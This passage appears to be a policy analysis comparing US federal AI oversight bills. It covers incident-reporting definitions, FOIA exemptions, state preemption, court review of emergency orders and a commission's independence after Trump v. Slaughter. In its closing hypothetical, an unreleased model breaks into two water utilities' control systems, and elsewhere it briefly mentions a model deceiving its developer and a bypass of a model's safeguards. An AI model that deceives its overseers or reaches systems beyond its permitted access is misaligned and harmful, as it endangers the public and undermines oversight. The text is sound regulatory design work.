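The effect of any rule about publishing incidents depends on how it defines an incident. The June draft's definition included "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". The July bill dropped that phrase and added two others, covering actual catastrophic harm and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows greater danger. A way round a model's safeguards, like the one that officials cited against Fable 5, would clearly have been reportable under the June draft, but probably would not be under the July bill unless it led to something worse.

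The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

Publishing a notice about each incident, as in nuclear regulation, is a better model than publishing an annual total. Reactor operators must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about certain events within one, four or eight hours, depending on their seriousness. The commission posts short notices that name the plant and describe what happened, but withholds some security details. An AI office could publish a similar paragraph about each incident. Companies would dislike being named for minor failures, and some might define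 failures more narrowly to avoid it, which is another reason to have an outside investigator.

The July bill would completely exempt the auditors' reports and supporting materials from FOIA, but it doesn't clearly exempt incident reports. It tells the under secretary to limit access to incident reports to staff who need to know. That instruction probably isn't enough to exempt them, because since 2009 a new law that creates a FOIA exemption has had to cite the relevant paragraph of FOIA. Journalists could therefore request an incident report, and officials would have to justify each deletion under the usual exemptions. The drafters may have omitted the exemption by mistake, in which case a later draft could easily add it.

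A public register could reveal actions that officials take without a formal order. The July bill requires only a list of the large developers that have registered. Officials could also log every request they make to a developer to delay, limit or change a model. Such a log would have recorded the request to restrict GPT-5.6 and Clayton's instruction to Anthropic about the visa forms. Similarly, the Federal Communications Commission usually requires people who lobby it about pending rules to file a public summary within two business days. The log should cover phone calls too, because officials might otherwise make their requests by phone, as Japan's nuclear regulators could under their rules.

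For formal restrictions, the Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and the reasons for lifting an order. That list does not include provisional orders, which can last 45 days. If one expired, the public might never receive an official explanation.

Deadlines for declassification would have to be much shorter than normal. Under the standing executive order on classification, officials who can't name an earlier date usually mark information for release after ten years. A model's test results lose most of their sensitivity sooner than that. Security researchers at Google generally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. An AI office could use the same period for a flaw in a model and require officials to give a written reason for any extension. Some material, such as a model's recipe for a biological weapon, should stay secret permanently.

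### Leaving room for states and judges

If stronger state laws survive, state officials can keep demanding information that a federal office doesn't collect. Trahan's November revision would let those laws stand, but it leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective", a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If the under secretary decided, the central office could remove a rival source of information. A court would be slower but would have no interest in removing that source.

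State officials would also keep some access under the July version. An attorney general could opt in to receive companies' incident reports and, separately, the auditors' reports. This would partly replace the reports that states now receive directly, but states would depend on the federal office to forward them and would have no separate version to check them against.

Industry objects to the cost of inconsistent state rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said such rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, responded to the idea of suspending state laws for three years by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of the Electronic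 Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct contradictions to the courts.

Schruers's group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Frontier safety laws apply mostly to a few very large developers, so the argument about small businesses is weaker for them.

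Under the July bill, courts would usually become involved late. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it on the developer, who then has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary appoints the hearing officer and has 30 days from the request to decide. Unlike Anthropic in June, the developer gets to see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports it. But no court can review the order on ordinary grounds until the Secretary replaces it with a final one, up to seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer asked for a hearing the day after being served and the Secretary used all the time allowed, the final order would come 38 days after the provisional one.

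Under this bill, too, an order as short as the 18-day restriction on Fable 5 could therefore end without a ruling. The bill makes an exception for claims that its emergency section, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether a company could use that exception to argue that the Secretary had punished it for its opinions, as Anthropic argued the Pentagon had done to it.

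Surveillance law has a workable compromise between speed and court review. In an emergency, the US Attorney General can approve national security surveillance immediately but must apply to a court within seven days. The same rule for AI would let the Secretary stop a model at once and bring the developer's case before a judge within about a week. Anthropic's proposal to require a court order first would better protect developers from a mistaken or vindictive decision, but it would delay the stop by some hours.

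### A commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The president used to be unable to dismiss a commission's members over a disagreement, a protection that none of these designs can fully replace. By law, a president could remove an FTC member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a limit the Supreme Court upheld in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of those grounds, and Slaughter sued. In June 2026 the Court sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and ended the protection.

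The Supreme Court had earlier suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case. An AI commission that wrote rules and issued orders would be much more like the FTC than the Federal Reserve, so Congress may not be able to protect its members from removal by the president.

Congress can still create a commission with several members, staggered terms and Senate confirmation. Its members can vote against a decision and publish their reasons, and the open-meetings law applies. But a member who dissents now risks dismissal, and the president can leave the other party's seats empty.

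The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five seats, but on 1 July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal rules. Trump had dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, who were therefore not there to question the idea. The objection came from outside the agency, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the FTC that it had no authority to displace state law.

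A commission might still be worth having because its votes are public and the dismissal of a member is at least visible. But it costs more than a single head and can stop working if it loses its quorum. After *Slaughter*, the case for a commission over a single-headed agency is fairly weak unless Congress also adds checks that don't depend on a member's courage, such as automatic reports to committees. Those checks would work about as well under a single head.

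### What the bills contain

The table compares the June draft with both versions of the FRONTIER Act. By the end of November, Trahan had released only a summary of that month's revision, so several of its entries cannot be completed until the text is released.

| Design | June draft | July FRONTIER Act | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Text unpublished |
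| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Text unpublished |
| Outside audits | Twice a year for the largest developers | Yearly for large developers; at least every six months for very large ones | Text unpublished |
| GAO's task | Federal AI adoption and burdensome laws | The market for auditors | Text unpublished |
| Separate accident investigator | None | None | Text unpublished |
| Judge's role in stopping a model | An attorney general asks a court to block it | Reviews final orders only | Text unpublished |
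| State laws | Displaced for three years if aimed at model development | Displaced on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Stronger laws survive |

The July bill is better than the June draft on speed but worse on whistleblowers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a different kind of proposal because it would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. That agency's openness would depend on the statute creating it, which Congress might write in a hurry.

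### Leaks, trade secrets and delay

Giving more people complete copies of secret material makes leaks more likely, and a list of flaws in American models would be useful to a foreign spy service. But committee staff could read the most dangerous material at the agency, as European auditors now do at the European Central Bank, without taking copies away. Keeping everything in one office is also risky. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, admitted that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its systems.

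Companies will also worry about trade secrets. The July bill lets them redact published reports but requires them to describe what they removed and why. The under secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can have a company's redactions to an auditor's report reviewed within 30 days. Journalists and researchers can't request a review, although they are the most likely to notice a missing passage. Congress could let them do so too, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests so that a few people don't overwhelm the office.

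Most of these designs apply after officials act, so they avoid the delay that is a fair objection to prior checks. A notice to a committee three days after an order doesn't slow the order, and neither does an investigator's later report. Officials would still have to do paperwork during a crisis. The burden would be largest in the first week, when the same few experts might have to brief the Secretary, the judge and the committees.

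### One emergency, day by day

A modest package could add five rules to the July bill:

1. Cleared committee staff receive serious incident reports when the under secretary does.
2. An emergency order expires after seven days unless a judge confirms it.
3. The Secretary publishes a one-page notice of each order within three days, and sends the committees written reasons for each refusal to issue one.
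4. An independent investigator can subpoena both the company and the government.
5. Companies can't retaliate against employees who report dangers to the office, Congress or the investigator.

Suppose a developer testing an unreleased model finds that it has entered the control systems of two water companies. The model could have changed the dose of chemicals in the water, but apparently did not. The developer warns both companies and files its report two days later.

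| Day | Event | With the five rules | July bill as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Developer files its report | Under secretary, participating state attorneys general and committee staff have it | Under secretary and participating state attorneys general have it |
| 3 | Secretary suspends all use of the model | Developer receives the order | Same |
| 6 | Notice deadline | Committees have the order and its basis; the public has a one-page notice | Committees have the order and its basis |
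| 10 | Seven days after the order | A judge has heard both sides and confirmed, narrowed or ended it | No review on ordinary grounds |
| 35 | Secretary lifts the order after a fix | Public sees the reasons for lifting it | Same |
| About 400 | Inquiry ends | Investigator reports on the developer and the government | Perhaps a line in the annual totals |

The public notice on day 6 would name the developer, the legal power and the scope of the order. It would leave out the water companies' names and the method the model used, which other attackers might try. Reporters would know whom to call, and an employee who thought the developer's report was incomplete would know that an investigation was under way.

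The judge might make a practical difference on day 10. The Secretary's order stopped all use of the model, including the tests the developer needed to find the cause. After hearing both sides, with help from a court-appointed expert, the judge could let those tests continue on machines with no outside connection. The judge could also defer to the Secretary, but the hearing would still have forced the government to set out its evidence while the order was in force.

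If the Secretary had looked at the report on day 3 and decided to do nothing, the two versions would differ much more. Under the July bill there would be no order, so the committees would receive no notice and a court would have nothing to review. Under the five rules, committee staff would have the developer's report from day 2 and the Secretary's reasons by day 6, and could ask the water companies whether they agreed.
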